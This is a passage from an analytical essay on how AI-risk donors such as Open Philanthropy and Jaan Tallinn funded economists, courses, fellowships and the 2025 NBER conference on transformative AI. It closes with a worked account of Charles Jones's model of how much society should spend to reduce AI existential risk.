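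It is hard to say who attended the meeting. In their research agenda later that year, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, thanked "numerous participants" without naming them. A list of names would help show whether the meeting mainly strengthened a small circle of people who already had grants from AI risk donors or widened it to include labour or trade economists new to the subject.

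The Future of Life Institute helped to pay for another meeting, Threshold 2030, held in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024. Convergence Analysis, a research group, and the forecasting platform Metaculus hosted it. According to the *Conference Report*, 30 economists, policy experts and professional forecasters considered three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030 and what each would mean for the economy. The participants came from universities including MIT, Stanford and the Warsaw School of Economics, and from other organisations including Google, OpenAI, the OECD and Open Philanthropy, which is itself an AI risk donor.

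### The research agenda

Brynjolfsson and colleagues finished a draft of their agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, in November 2024. The draft has 16 questions under eight headings. It isn't clear whether they had planned the paper before the Asilomar meeting.

| Subject | Number of questions | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4 | Which shortages would do most to limit output? |
| Invention | 1 | How would AI change the speed and direction of discovery? |
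| Income | 3 | What would happen to wages and employment? |
| Concentration of power | 2 | Could a few companies or countries come to dominate the economy? |
| Geopolitics | 1 | How would AI change trade, security and relations between states? |
| Information | 2 | Would accurate information spread more easily, or misinformation? |
| Safety | 2 | How should society weigh growth against existential risk? |
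| Meaning | 1 | How would people find purpose if machines did the work? |

Only two of the 16 questions are about the AI risk donors' main concern, although some others, such as those on power and geopolitics, bear on it. Most of the list would look familiar to an economist who had never heard of these donors. This probably helped the agenda reach a wider audience, and it suggests that the workshop's funding didn't narrow the authors' interests to catastrophe.

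On safety, the draft applies an idea that Korinek had used for financial crises. A company that is first to build a more capable system keeps much of the profit, but everyone bears the risk if the system is dangerous. Each company therefore has a reason to move faster than would be best for society, just as each bank has a reason to borrow too much. Economists have many remedies for this sort of problem, including taxes, liability rules and agreements between countries, but most of them require measuring the harm, and nobody has a reliable way to measure existential risk.

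The draft also proposes ways to tell whether a transformation has started. One is a public "dashboard" that would keep Nordhaus's tests up to date and add other measures, such as AI systems' energy use, how easily machines replace workers in each occupation, long-term interest rates, and the rates at which companies start and fail. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that no single measure marks the boundary. They reject a simple count of automated tasks, for example, because machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800, and people moved on to new ones.

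In a 2023 paper, Tamay Besiroglu and others found that capital's share of spending on AI research was rising, which could mean that machines will soon be able to improve machines without being held back by a shortage of human researchers. Daron Acemoglu, however, calculated in 2024 that automating only the tasks AI was clearly on course to take over would add little to growth. Both results can be true because the first concerns a single industry and the second concerns the whole economy over a limited period.

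Another proposal is to estimate the value of free services through large online experiments in which people choose between a service and a sum of money. If AI makes many services free, they may add almost nothing to GDP even when people value them highly. The most speculative method is to test policies in simulated economies where AI agents stand in for people. Such a simulation is only as good as the agents' resemblance to real people, and nobody can check that resemblance against an economy that doesn't exist yet.

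In their agenda, the three economists complained that society was spending heavily on building transformative AI and very little on understanding its economics, and they called for working groups, partnerships and institutional support. The agenda was thus partly a case for more funding. By June 2025 they were revising a version for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, and an NBER version followed. They later organised the NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025*, with support from the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft.

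The draft does not mention the AI risk donors' money. Its acknowledgments credit the Stanford Digital Economy Lab with funding and support, but by the end of 2024 one of those donors had given the lab's director a large gift, and another had very probably given one to the lab's workshop.

### Tallinn's gift to Brynjolfsson

That large gift was $400,000 from Jaan Tallinn, more than three times the size of the workshop gift. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee lists it for 2024 under the name "Economics of Transformative AI", as a gift to Stanford for Brynjolfsson's work there.

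This committee looks for people who might advance its priorities and approaches them, so Brynjolfsson didn't apply for the money as he would have in Tallinn's main grant rounds. Tallinn discusses possible grants with two of the fund's advisers, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and a few anonymous voters approve or reject each one. They gave no reasons for this gift. The committee's 2024 list has 28 entries totaling about $16.6 million, of which economics at Stanford received roughly 2.4%. The largest entry was $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

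The donor's initiative shows that somebody in Tallinn's circle thought economics worth seeking out. Brynjolfsson may not have needed persuading, since he had worked on the economics of information technology for decades and had a well-known laboratory with other supporters. The gift may have shifted his attention from current AI to transformative AI, or it may have paid for a shift he was already making. The month of the gift is unknown, so it could have come before or after the Asilomar meeting.

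### Trammell and Halperin at Stanford

Brynjolfsson and colleagues thanked two younger economists, Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, for research assistance on the agenda. Both were postdoctoral researchers at Brynjolfsson's lab and had spent time at the Global Priorities Institute.

Trammell was finishing his Oxford doctorate and was still an affiliate of the institute when Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, listed him as an incoming postdoc. At Stanford he worked with Brynjolfsson and Charles Jones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page on Trammell describes two lines of research that continue his earlier papers. He is studying how far research depends on experiments that must be run one after another, and how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect the danger they pose. With Brynjolfsson, he is looking for the trends that would appear in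 economic statistics at the start of full automation.

This work therefore had a new host before the Oxford institute closed in July 2025. Stanford later made Trammell a research scholar. Forethought's *Philip Trammell* lists a second employer, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and received $600,000 from Tallinn in 2024. It is not clear who paid for the Stanford post. Tallinn's gift to Brynjolfsson is an obvious candidate, since it was for similar work at the same lab, but Stanford has many sources of money. Open Philanthropy's only documented payment for Trammell's work at Stanford is $165,000 for a summer course, according to Good Ventures.

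Halperin came from a different part of economics and wrote his MIT thesis on monetary policy. In his job market paper, he and Daniele Caratelli concluded that when firms find it costly to change their prices, a central bank should stabilize wages rather than inflation. But his CV (Halperin 2023) also lists a paper with Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish on what financial markets indicate about transformative AI.

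They argued that investors who expect transformative AI should push up real interest rates, which are interest rates after allowing for inflation. The reasoning follows from a standard equation:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's model. People have little or no reason to save if they expect to become much richer or die soon, so lenders become scarce and interest rates rise.

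Suppose impatience is 1% a year and γ is 1. With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people come to expect 10% growth, or if they still expect 2% growth but see an 8% yearly chance of extinction. Investors can't tell from the interest rate whether AI will go well, but a low rate on long-term loans suggests that they expect neither outcome soon.

Some economists had doubted that expectations of growth affect interest rates in this way. Halperin and his co-authors used inflation-linked bonds and surveys from many countries to show that higher expected growth leads to higher long-term real rates. Their method still relies on investors having thought seriously about AI. If most haven't, low rates mean only that the market is unprepared. Government borrowing and central banks' decisions also move rates, so a rise would be hard to attribute to AI. Brynjolfsson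 and colleagues nevertheless included interest rates among the measures for their dashboard.

Halperin's career is closer than Korinek's to what a donor funding recruitment would hope for. He held a fellowship at the Global Priorities Institute in 2022, and in 2023 he won first prize in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest for essays on AI risk. After finishing his doctorate in 2024, he spent a year at Brynjolfsson's lab, then joined the University of Virginia as an assistant professor in autumn 2025. The university now employs him to work on monetary economics and AI, according to the University of Virginia's *Basil Halperin*.

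Halperin may have been interested in AI before the fellowship, in which case the donors rewarded an interest he already had. His main credential on the job market was a paper on monetary policy, so his appointment doesn't prove that economics departments would hire someone who worked only on transformative AI.

Some of the money for Basil Halperin's year at Stanford may have come from sources other than the AI risk donors. The Stanford Center on Longevity's page *Basil Halperin* lists him as a fellow of its New Map of Life programme, with Brynjolfsson as his adviser and a project on how AI affects the economics of longer lives. The centre doesn't give the fellowship's value or say whether it covered his salary. The lab has since advertised another two-year post on economics and transformative AI, starting in autumn 2026.

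### A much larger grant at MIT

The four grants to Korinek and Stanford described above, excluding the summer course, total $701,064, and Open Philanthropy gave nearly 30 times as much to one research group at MIT.

Neil Thompson, the group's director, studies how progress in computing and AI affects science and the economy. Open Philanthropy first supported him in November 2020, with a grant later increased to $550,688. It funded him to study how better algorithms affect economic growth, collect data on the computing power that AI systems use, and estimate the cost of building those systems. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* lists a second grant, of $13,277,348 over four years, to hire staff and expand the work. Awards of $2,911,324 in 2023, recorded by Good Ventures, and $3.6 million in 2025, recorded by Open Philanthropy, bring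 the total to about $20.3 million.

Whether this counts as funding for academic economics depends on how broadly the field is defined. Thompson works in MIT's business school and its computer science laboratory, not its economics department. MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project* describes a group of computer scientists, economists and management researchers who study how progress in computing creates growth. That is a central question in the economics of transformative AI, but much of the group's work measures the technology itself. Economists can use its estimates in growth models, though building those models is a different kind of research.

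Some effective altruists questioned whether the grants reduced existential risk. One reader replied to *Thoughts on this $16.7M AI safety grant*, a forum post about the first three awards, that Open Philanthropy had never described them as AI safety grants and had funded research on trends in AI and computing. Another, who disclosed ties to Thompson's group, argued that forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects were valuable, and more so from someone with academic standing. Open Philanthropy filed the grants under risks from advanced AI, so the critics' question had some basis. But a donor who wants to know how soon dangerous systems might arrive has good reason to fund data on computing power and costs, even if the research makes no system safer.

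The group appears to rely heavily on Open Philanthropy. It has raised more than $25 million since 2019, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson*, and Open Philanthropy's awards could make up as much as four-fifths of that. If those awards ended, a group of that size would be hard to keep together.

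## Courses and fellowships for young economists, 2018 to 2026

Korinek, Brynjolfsson and Thompson already had university posts when AI risk donors began to support them. A field that relies on a few established researchers can fade when they retire or lose interest, so a donor who wants it to last has reason to pay for students too. Doctoral students in economics choose a subject early, and those who get academic jobs may work on it for decades on a university salary. They also teach, supervise students and review papers for journals. If a few thousand dollars changes what one of them studies, the donor gets far more research than the same money would buy from a professor.

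It is hard to tell when a course has led a student into the field, because students who apply for a course on transformative AI are usually interested in it already. Gleave's warning about taking credit for PhD students' careers applies even more to a programme lasting a few weeks. Students also take a risk by choosing this subject, because hiring committees may be wary of a thesis about technology that doesn't exist yet. Halperin, for one, went on the job market with a paper on monetary policy.

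### Open Philanthropy's call for new people

Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, had a standing call for "capacity-building" projects, meaning training, events, groups and media that bring people into work on AI risk or help those already doing it. The August 2026 version of *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists the economics of AI as one of five fields that Coefficient Giving staff want to build, along with technical alignment research, model evaluation and forecasting, AI governance, and information security. The 2025 version, published under the old name, was almost the same and also included economics.

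Staff also gave examples of events they might support, including a conference where economists would apply their own tools to transformative AI and a workshop on governing explosive growth. None of the three training programmes they listed as past grants was for economists.

The call mostly excludes research. Staff wrote that they were unlikely to use it to fund an academic lab's general research, though they might pay for a course or fellowship that the lab ran. Students who became interested through such a course would therefore usually have to find research funding elsewhere.

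### The Forethought Foundation's fellows

The earliest of the fellowships for doctoral students, run by the Forethought Foundation, was not specifically about AI. The philosopher William MacAskill founded the organisation in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. It aimed to promote global priorities research outside Oxford. MacAskill also co-founded Forethought Research, a separate organisation.

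The foundation started by advertising five part-time Global Priorities Fellowships on PhilJobs for students of philosophy and economics, to begin in September 2019. Fellows received £5,000 for a year and could renew for a second. They could also attend an annual event in Oxford and apply for full funding of their degrees. The basic stipend was too small to live on, so it was more likely to affect what students worked on than whether they could afford a doctorate.

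The Forethought Foundation published short profiles of its fellows in *Global Priorities Fellows* and the lists for later years. The profiles show roughly how many fellows were economists and how many of those were interested in AI.

| Cohort | Fellows | Economists | Economists whose profile mentions AI or automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (only those who returned in 2020) | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 2020 | 19 | 8 | 1 |
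| 2021 | 37 | 19 | 2 |
| 2022 | 37 | 18 | 4 |
| **Total** | **107** | **55** | **7** |

The count of economists includes students of neighbouring subjects such as health economics and sustainable development, and another reader might classify one or two people differently. The foundation later began sharing an application process with the Global Priorities Institute's summer programme. According to the institute, everyone accepted for the programme then received a fellowship unless they declined it, which may explain some of the growth in numbers.

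Most of the economists studied poverty, health, climate or human behaviour. Lisa Ho, at MIT, was interested in health care and education in low-income countries. Jonas Kurle, at Oxford, worked on statistical methods for detecting sudden changes in data. A few were interested in AI, including Ali Merali at Yale, who wanted to model strategic interactions between people and AI systems, and Risto Uuk in Tallinn, who was studying automation and jobs. In Forethought Foundation profiles from 2022, Eric Donald of Boston University mentioned the question of how the tax code should respond to automation, and Nicholas Emery-Xu of UCLA mentioned machine learning's effects on growth and the risks of technological competition.

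These profiles probably understate the programme's eventual connection with AI, because students' interests change. Halperin's profile lists monetary economics, long-run growth and theory, and doesn't mention AI. Trammell's, from 2019, is about charitable trusts that would grow for hundreds of years before spending their money. In 2021, the Forethought Foundation listed Aschenbrenner as a student of growth and existential risk who was about to join its staff.

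Some fellows came to AI from subjects far from the donors' concerns. Brian Jabarian was studying political and economic institutions during the fellowship. Jabarian, who was due to become an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in September 2026, now studies how employers use AI in hiring, including through an experiment with automated job interviews. That research concerns systems already in use, and many economists with no tie to these donors took up similar questions after ChatGPT's release. Other fellows, such as Mattie Toma, a 2020 fellow, kept to behavioural questions. It is unclear what most of the 55 economists went on to do.

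The programme was cheap. One year's stipend for each of the 55 would have totalled £275,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research*, it gave the foundation a similar amount, £278,488, but for general work promoting academic research. Other donors may have paid for the stipends.

According to the Forethought Foundation's *Forethought Global Priorities Fellowship*, the fellowship merged with the Global Priorities Institute's summer programme in 2023. The foundation closed the following year. The institute ran no programme in 2024 and planned another for June and July 2025, but it isn't clear whether it took place before the institute closed.

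### Two weeks at Stanford

In the summers of 2022 and 2023, Trammell organised a course in Oxford on economic theory relevant to effective altruism. In August 2025 he expanded its material on AI into a two-week course at Stanford, with help from Zachary Mazlish, an Oxford doctoral student who had worked with Halperin on interest rates.

In *Stanford summer course economics of transformative AI*, Trammell told applicants that teaching would be free, but that help with travel, food and rooms would depend on how much money he raised, and that he might have to cancel the course. Open Philanthropy contributed $165,000 under its capacity-building call, and Good Ventures describes the expected audience as mostly graduate students from Stanford and other American universities. Forty-eight students came from around the world. If the gift covered all expenses, the course cost about $3,400 a student,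 compared with less than $4 for each enrolment in Korinek's online course.

For that price, students got far more teaching and the company of other students. The course had about 35 hours of lectures, with two 90-minute lectures every weekday and three more in an optional opening weekend that reviewed the basic economics. A reader on the forum asked how it differed from a new online course by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety. Trammell said that BlueDot's course relied on readings and discussion and was for a broader audience, whereas his was mainly lectures for people with graduate training in economics.

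The first week covered economic growth. Students began with task-based models of the kind Aghion and colleagues had used, then studied the automation of research, and then economies in which machines do everything. One lecture compared full automation with the Malthusian past, when extra output led to population growth instead of lasting gains in income.

Task-based models also give a quick way to estimate the effect of current AI:

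gain in output ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If AI cuts costs by 30% in tasks that account for 5% of the economy, output rises by about 1.5%, or 0.15% a year over ten years. The reading on this subject included papers by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who disagree about which numbers to use. Multiplying the cost saving by the tasks' share of the economy works only for small changes. If machines took over most work, they would also change investment, wages and the pace of research, and economists need a full growth model to follow all of these at once.

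Brynjolfsson taught a lecture on the productivity J-curve, his explanation for why a useful technology may seem disappointing at first. Firms that adopt it have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Statisticians count much of this as a cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when the unrecorded investment raises output. If he is right, weak productivity figures in the early years of AI are poor evidence that its effects will stay small.

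The second week opened with three lectures on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve with more computing power and training data, and on how to build these patterns into growth models. Other lectures covered finance, inequality, AI safety and governance. The governance reading included work on races between AI developers and on regulating a technology with uncertain harms. Students were given arguments for longtermism by Nick Bostrom, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, and a critical paper by David Thorstad. Charles Jones and Tom Houlden provided material on the trade-off between growth and existential risk, and the next lecture had the same title as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper.

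Open Philanthropy paid for the course out of a programme on AI risk, but only four of the 20 main lectures were mostly about AI's dangers or how to control them, while ten were about growth. A doctoral student interested only in productivity could have found most of the course useful. Donors need to reach such students if the subject is to spread beyond people who already worry about catastrophe.

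The syllabus also suggests that the field was still closely connected. It listed finished or unfinished papers by at least five of the Forethought Foundation's economists: Trammell, Aschenbrenner, Halperin, Emery-Xu and Andrew Koh, who had begun his doctorate at MIT as a 2021 fellow. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher from the same cohort, supplied much of the reading on AI safety. This is some evidence that the earlier fellowship supported people who went on to produce relevant work. But Trammell had contributed to this literature himself, and another organiser might have chosen more papers by labour economists.

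### Who came, and what they wanted changed

On the course page, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 32 of the 48 students were in economics PhD programmes or about to start one. Another 13 were researchers or research assistants at universities and think tanks, two were undergraduates, and one was a computer science PhD student. Trammell therefore reached his intended audience. A large majority of participants said they would strongly recommend the course.

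Some participants asked for more time to meet one another and share research ideas. A student who is the only one in a department with an unusual interest gains a lot from knowing a few others who share it, and recorded lectures can't provide that contact.

Others wanted a review session on AI itself, to match the opening weekend on economics. Students who can solve a growth model may know little about how AI systems work or what limits them, and they need to know this to judge whether a model's assumptions about machines are plausible.

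In their most searching criticism, participants asked for a clearer link between the small effects that economists can measure now, such as time saved on particular tasks, and models of the much larger effects that more advanced AI might have. The syllabus included both, but there is no settled method of getting from one to the other. If AI saves a firm 20% of its programmers' time, for example, economists can't infer from that how easily machines could replace programmers altogether. Trammell and Brynjolfsson's search for early signs of full automation in economic statistics is one attempt to connect the two.

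The organisers said they would use the feedback in future, but they didn't run the course in the summer of 2026. They gave no reason and named no successor course, though they invited people to register interest in any similar programme. Trammell's new posts may have left him less time, or the organisers may not have secured funding. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving was still inviting proposals for training in the economics of AI.

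One summer is too little to establish a regular route into the field, but the course's slides, exercises and recordings of most lectures are still online. The organisers also shared the files behind the slides and allowed anyone to alter them, so a lecturer elsewhere could teach much of the course without a grant. If three of the 32 doctoral students took up the subject because of those two weeks, Open Philanthropy would have paid $55,000 for each, a fifth of what it spent on Hanson's three-year project. It won't be clear for some years whether any did, because economics doctorates are long and journals are slow to publish.

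### Stripe, the Center for AI Safety and a group in Cambridge

By 2025 other organisations were also offering young economists time or money to work on AI.

| Programme | Length | Planned places | Support for each fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, 2025 | A research grant with follow-up conferences | 15 to 20 | At least $10,000 |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, summer 2025 | Two months | Up to 15 | $8,000 and housing |
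| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, summer 2026 | Nine weeks | 30 | $10,000, housing and up to $10,000 of computing |
| Center for AI Safety, AI and Society Fellowship, 2026 | Three months | Not stated | $25,000 |

A fellowship from Stripe, a payments company, came closest to the aims of the Stanford course. Stripe invited graduate students and early-career researchers to study any aspect of the economics of AI, but preferred work on transformative AI and work of lasting importance. Applicants did not need experience in the subject or a project proposal. Graduate students could ask for extra money to replace teaching pay, and all fellows were to present their ideas at a conference in San Francisco. Basic grants for 20 fellows would have cost $200,000, somewhat more than Open Philanthropy's gift for the Stanford course.

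Stripe also offered possible access to its own data and its customers'. Academics rarely see payment records, which could show, for instance, how quickly new AI businesses grow or what their customers stop buying. Such data might help with the gap that Stanford's students had noticed, although it covers only businesses that use Stripe.

Stripe isn't an AI risk donor, so its programme is some evidence that the subject can attract other money. But the programme drew on people and ideas already connected with those donors. Halperin, who led the fellowship, had been a Global Priorities Fellow less than three years earlier. The programme used much the same definition of transformative AI as Karnofsky had, referred applicants to Brynjolfsson's lab for examples, and advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum. The donors' earlier spending may have helped to bring in Stripe's support, or Stripe may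 simply have hired one of the few economists who knew the subject well.

Stripe wanted research that was done quickly but also good enough for top economics journals. These aims conflict because those journals often take years to publish a paper, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation that works to reduce risks from AI, designed its 2026 fellowship for scholars in economics, law, international relations and related subjects. Fellows worked in its offices from June to August on projects they chose. The centre asked for an early result within those three months, such as a draft, a lecture series or a course for others in the fellow's discipline. Two of the eight professors it announced as speakers were economists, one from Stanford and one from Virginia. Donors' support for academic economists was already concentrated at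 those two universities.

The centre had run a similar fellowship for philosophers in 2023, which it credits with more than 25 papers, a special issue of a leading journal and a forthcoming book from Oxford University Press. Comparable output from economists would add substantially to a small literature. But their first results may take longer, because economists may need to collect data and tend to publish fewer, longer papers. It is unclear who paid for the 2026 programme.

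Economics was a smaller part of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's summer fellowship in Massachusetts. Open Philanthropy gave $350,000 for the 2025 programme under the same call as the Stanford course, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2025). That is about $23,000 for each of the 15 places, almost seven times the Stanford figure, but fellows stayed much longer and had individual supervision. The stated purpose was AI safety research, with no mention of economics.

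In 2026 the initiative doubled the number of places. AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* lists the economics of transformative AI among mostly technical subjects. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), the economics option covers growth, productivity, jobs, industrial strategy, market concentration and the politics of AI governance. Fellows met mentors for an hour or two a week. Economists who joined would have worked beside people studying how AI systems function, and could have gained from them the technical knowledge that some of Stanford's students felt they lacked.

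In *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative mentions former fellows who joined AI safety organisations, published at machine learning conferences or briefed policymakers in Washington. It mentions none who wrote an economics paper or joined an economics department.

It is too early to judge these three programmes by what their economists have published, and none of the sponsors has said publicly how many took part. The planned numbers are small. Even if economists had filled every place at Stripe and a third of those in Cambridge in 2026, the two programmes together would have supported about 30 of them, roughly as many as the doctoral economists who attended Trammell's lectures.

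Students can also enter the subject without going through the donors' networks. The Sloan Foundation, which supported the NBER's early conferences on AI, also supports an NBER tutorial for graduate students. Such a tutorial connects them with established professors from across economics, whereas Trammell and Halperin both looked for applicants on a forum for effective altruists.

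## The NBER conference, the economists' statement and larger funders, 2025 to 2026

The NBER had held conferences on the economics of AI since 2017. On 18 and 19 September 2025 it held its first on transformative AI, at Stanford. Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, who had written the research agenda together, organised it. Within a year the three had helped to gather support from hundreds of colleagues for a public warning, and money from two AI companies had far exceeded everything the AI risk donors had spent on the subject.

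### Sixteen papers on a technology that doesn't exist yet

Brynjolfsson opened the conference by asking contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume the existence of what Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase refers to millions of AI systems at least as able as the best human minds in almost every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Each contributor then had to work out how these systems would affect a particular part of the economy.

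Agrawal read from a talk that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had given at the first conference in 2017. Kahneman had said there was little people could do that computers wouldn't eventually do too.

Authors had 20 minutes to present, and another economist had 10 minutes to respond, according to the NBER. The resulting book has sixteen papers.

| Authors | Subject |
|---|---|
| Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb | The value of a sudden supply of machine "geniuses" |
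| Benjamin Jones | What would slow down AI research and development |
| Coyle and Poquiz | What GDP statistics would miss |
| Athey and Scott Morton | Monopoly power in the supply of AI |
| Hadfield and Koh | An economy in which AI agents buy, sell and negotiate |
| Shahidi and colleagues | Markets where AI agents make transactions almost free |
| Chatterji, Rock and Talamás | How firms would reorganise |
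| Manning and Aguirre | Which American workers could adapt to losing their jobs |
| Restrepo | Wages and growth once machines can do all essential work |
| Stevenson | Finding meaning without work |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Algorithms that help people make better choices |
| Brynjolfsson and Hitzig | Whether AI would favour central planning |
| Mullainathan and Rambachan | How algorithms change scientific methods |
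| Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet | How AI could damage the supply of information |
| Korinek and Lockwood | Taxation when wages shrink |
| Charles Jones | How much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe |

Pascual Restrepo assumed that machines can eventually do everything growth depends on, and concluded that labour's share of income would then approach zero even though people would still have jobs. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, by contrast, workers keep about two-thirds of income because a few essential tasks are never automated. In Restrepo's model, people are left with work that is useful but not essential, and their wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If a computer can do an hour of someone's work for $3, for instance, no employer has a reason to pay more than $3 for it.

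This would be a serious problem for governments that depend on taxing wages. Korinek and Lee Lockwood proposed that governments first shift from taxing work to taxing consumption, then tax autonomous AI systems directly once those systems do much of the economy's work. In their model, the best tax rate on AI systems depends on how patient people are, not on how productive the systems are.

Other contributors asked who would have power in such an economy. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton described a "double harm" to countries that import AI from a monopoly. Workers there lose jobs, and the monopolist's high prices reduce what everyone's income can buy, so a productive technology can leave the country worse off. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig reconsidered Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets beat central planners because knowledge is scattered among millions of people. If AI can collect and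 process that knowledge, central decisions may become more efficient, and who controls the AI would then be very important.

Joseph Stiglitz and Máximo Ventura-Bolet raised a problem that could limit AI. Original reporting and research cost money to produce. If AI systems pass on every finding immediately, the people who produce the findings can't earn much from them, so they produce less, and the systems have fewer reliable sources to learn from.

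Using data on existing jobs, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre found that many Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI could probably adapt well, but 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, were both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. This estimate is better supported than the others because it describes today's workers. It is of little use for predicting how workers would fare in an economy where machines can do nearly everything, since there might be no safe occupation to move to.

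In their introduction to the book, Agrawal and colleagues credit the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft with supporting the conference and name no AI risk donor. They also thank two people at Brynjolfsson's Stanford lab for organisational help. Jaan Tallinn's 2024 gift for Brynjolfsson's work may have supported the conference indirectly, but nothing in the public record connects the two. The lab has many other supporters. In his disclosure to the NBER, Brynjolfsson mentions industry, government and non-profit organisations.

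At least four of the sixteen papers have an author with a tie to the donors: Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Charles Jones and Andrew Koh, the former Forethought Foundation fellow. But the contributors included specialists in competition policy, labour, public finance and economic statistics, most of whom had built their careers on questions other than transformative AI. Only Charles Jones wrote mainly about human extinction.

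The NBER asks its authors not to recommend policies, so the contributors analysed taxes and safety spending without telling governments what to do. The organisers put the papers online quickly. "There is some urgency to get things out," Korinek said in a newspaper column carried by DT Next.

### Nine challenges

At about the same time, the organisers issued a new version of their research agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025). It lists nine "Grand Challenges", eight of which carry over from the 2024 draft: growth, innovation, income distribution, who holds power over decisions, trade and rivalry between countries, the flow of information, AI safety and human well-being.

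The new one, transition dynamics, is about how an economy gets from its present state to a transformed one. Two economies could end up equally rich, yet one might go through years of mass unemployment getting there because machines replaced workers faster than schools, firms and governments could respond. Most of the growth models written in the donors' circle compare long-run outcomes and mostly leave out those years. Restrepo covered them in his conference paper and found that the order in which machines take over tasks affects how costly the adjustment is.

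The three economists wrote that the greatest risks and opportunities of the coming decade lie in the gap between what AI can do and what institutions are ready for (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *Communications of the ACM* published the agenda in November 2026, so it reached computer scientists as well as economists.

The conference covered the nine subjects unevenly. Several papers were about innovation, work or the organisation of markets, but safety had only one.

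### How much to spend on preventing a catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones had asked whether faster growth was worth a risk of extinction. In his conference paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumed that companies would develop advanced AI anyway and asked how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. He admits that the question first struck him as too open-ended for standard economics.

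He started from the Covid-19 pandemic. The virus had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activities to avoid it. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. American government agencies also value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

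Jones's model has one period of T years, with a single risk of extinction at the end of it. Society divides its income per person (y) between consumption (c) and safety (x) to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, δ(x) is the extinction risk that remains after the safety spending, V is the value of the life people can expect afterwards, and β discounts that future. Society should keep adding to safety until the last dollar spent on it does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into:

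s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the effectiveness of that spending (the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%), and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If the risk is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. On this rough calculation, society should spend almost 2% of its income on safety.

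The full calculation needs a formula for how risk responds to money. Jones's formula is equivalent to:

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, f is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that one full year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable part, and the danger comes after ten years. Jones sets the curvature of utility at 2, discounts the future by 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations.

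The best choice in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in all. This eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk and cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
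| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

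These shares are too high by Jones's own figures, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. He calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, but the recommended programme costs 1.58 years of GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. For an average American, 15.8% of consumption over ten years is about $88,000. The programme lowers risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mistake seems to be that the model counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but only one year of its cost.

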